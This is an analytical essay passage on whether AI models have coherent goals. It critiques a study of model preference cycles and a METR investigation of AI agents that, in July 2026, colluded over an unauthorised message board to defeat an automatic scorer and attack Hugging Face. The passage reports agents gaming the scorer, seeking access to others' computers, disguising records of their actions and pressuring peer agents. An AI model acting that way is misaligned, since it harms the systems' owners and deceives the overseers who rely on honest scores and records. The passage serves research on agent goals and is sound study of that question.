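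A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. For a model that tossed a coin to choose between each pair, the probability would be 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

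The fall in circular preferences is a real finding that the questions didn't guarantee, but the method limits what we can infer from it. The model must answer "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference. An even split between two outcomes may be a sign of indifference or of a preferential gap, so a greater tendency to give firm answers doesn't by itself show that gaps have closed.

Some of the increase in decisiveness may also come from models understanding the questions better. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time when we average over both orders of the options, so it will look indifferent between all the outcomes.

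The questions are also about states of the world, so they don't test whether a model's preferences depend on how a state comes about. A model that would never break a promise might still rank 500 states consistently.

Finally, ranking outcomes is different from trying to bring them about. A model that had learned how people usually rank good and bad news could give answers with almost no cycles, just as the courier's forecaster can identify the best route without moving the robot. Mazeika and colleagues describe the rankings as something that could lead to goal-directed behaviour. To find out whether they do, we have to observe how models behave when they can act.

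### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get round an automatic scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines their aims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

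OpenAI had given each agent a computer security task and intended it to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Roughly 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and began working together to get the scorer to pass them anyway. About 700 later joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. They realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

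This is a clear case of wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense. When one approach failed, the agents tried others, divided up the work and kept returning to the problem of the score. They also wanted access to other people's computers, mainly for the information it might give them, which fits the theory of instrumental convergence. A twitching robot or a machine that chooses actions alphabetically would not behave like this.

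It is harder to say what the agents wanted. If each agent wanted only to pass its own task, that would explain why it looked for ways to cheat, but not why some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. The volunteers may have wanted the group to succeed, or they may have tended to do what other agents asked, since some agents recruited volunteers and pressured those with little left to lose. These explanations predict similar behaviour during the attack but different behaviour elsewhere.

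The agents were also pursuing their aim with a false belief about how they would be scored. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answer, but they didn't rely on it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

The models tried to make the record of their actions look legitimate, but seemed uninterested in changing the record of their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it. They may also have got that idea from a paper about the test. If the first explanation is right, they were following a habit from training instead of working out what would best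 serve their goal, as shard theory would lead us to expect.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. But these agents had already joined a board that was unauthorised. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, and METR studied only those that used the board, so we don't know how many of the others came across it and stayed away. We therefore can't conclude that 90% of such agents would attack a company if they had the chance.

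Yudkowsky is right that these agents were coherent enough to pursue a result over several days. But METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which suggests that this test didn't create the behaviour. METR did not investigate those cases, and it had to leave much of its analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

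The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents had fixed goals. Each was working on a task OpenAI had set, and the transcripts end when the runs do. Researchers could test whether an agent's goal would outlast its task by giving the agent a new task halfway through, telling it that the old score no longer counted, and seeing whether it kept trying to get that score.
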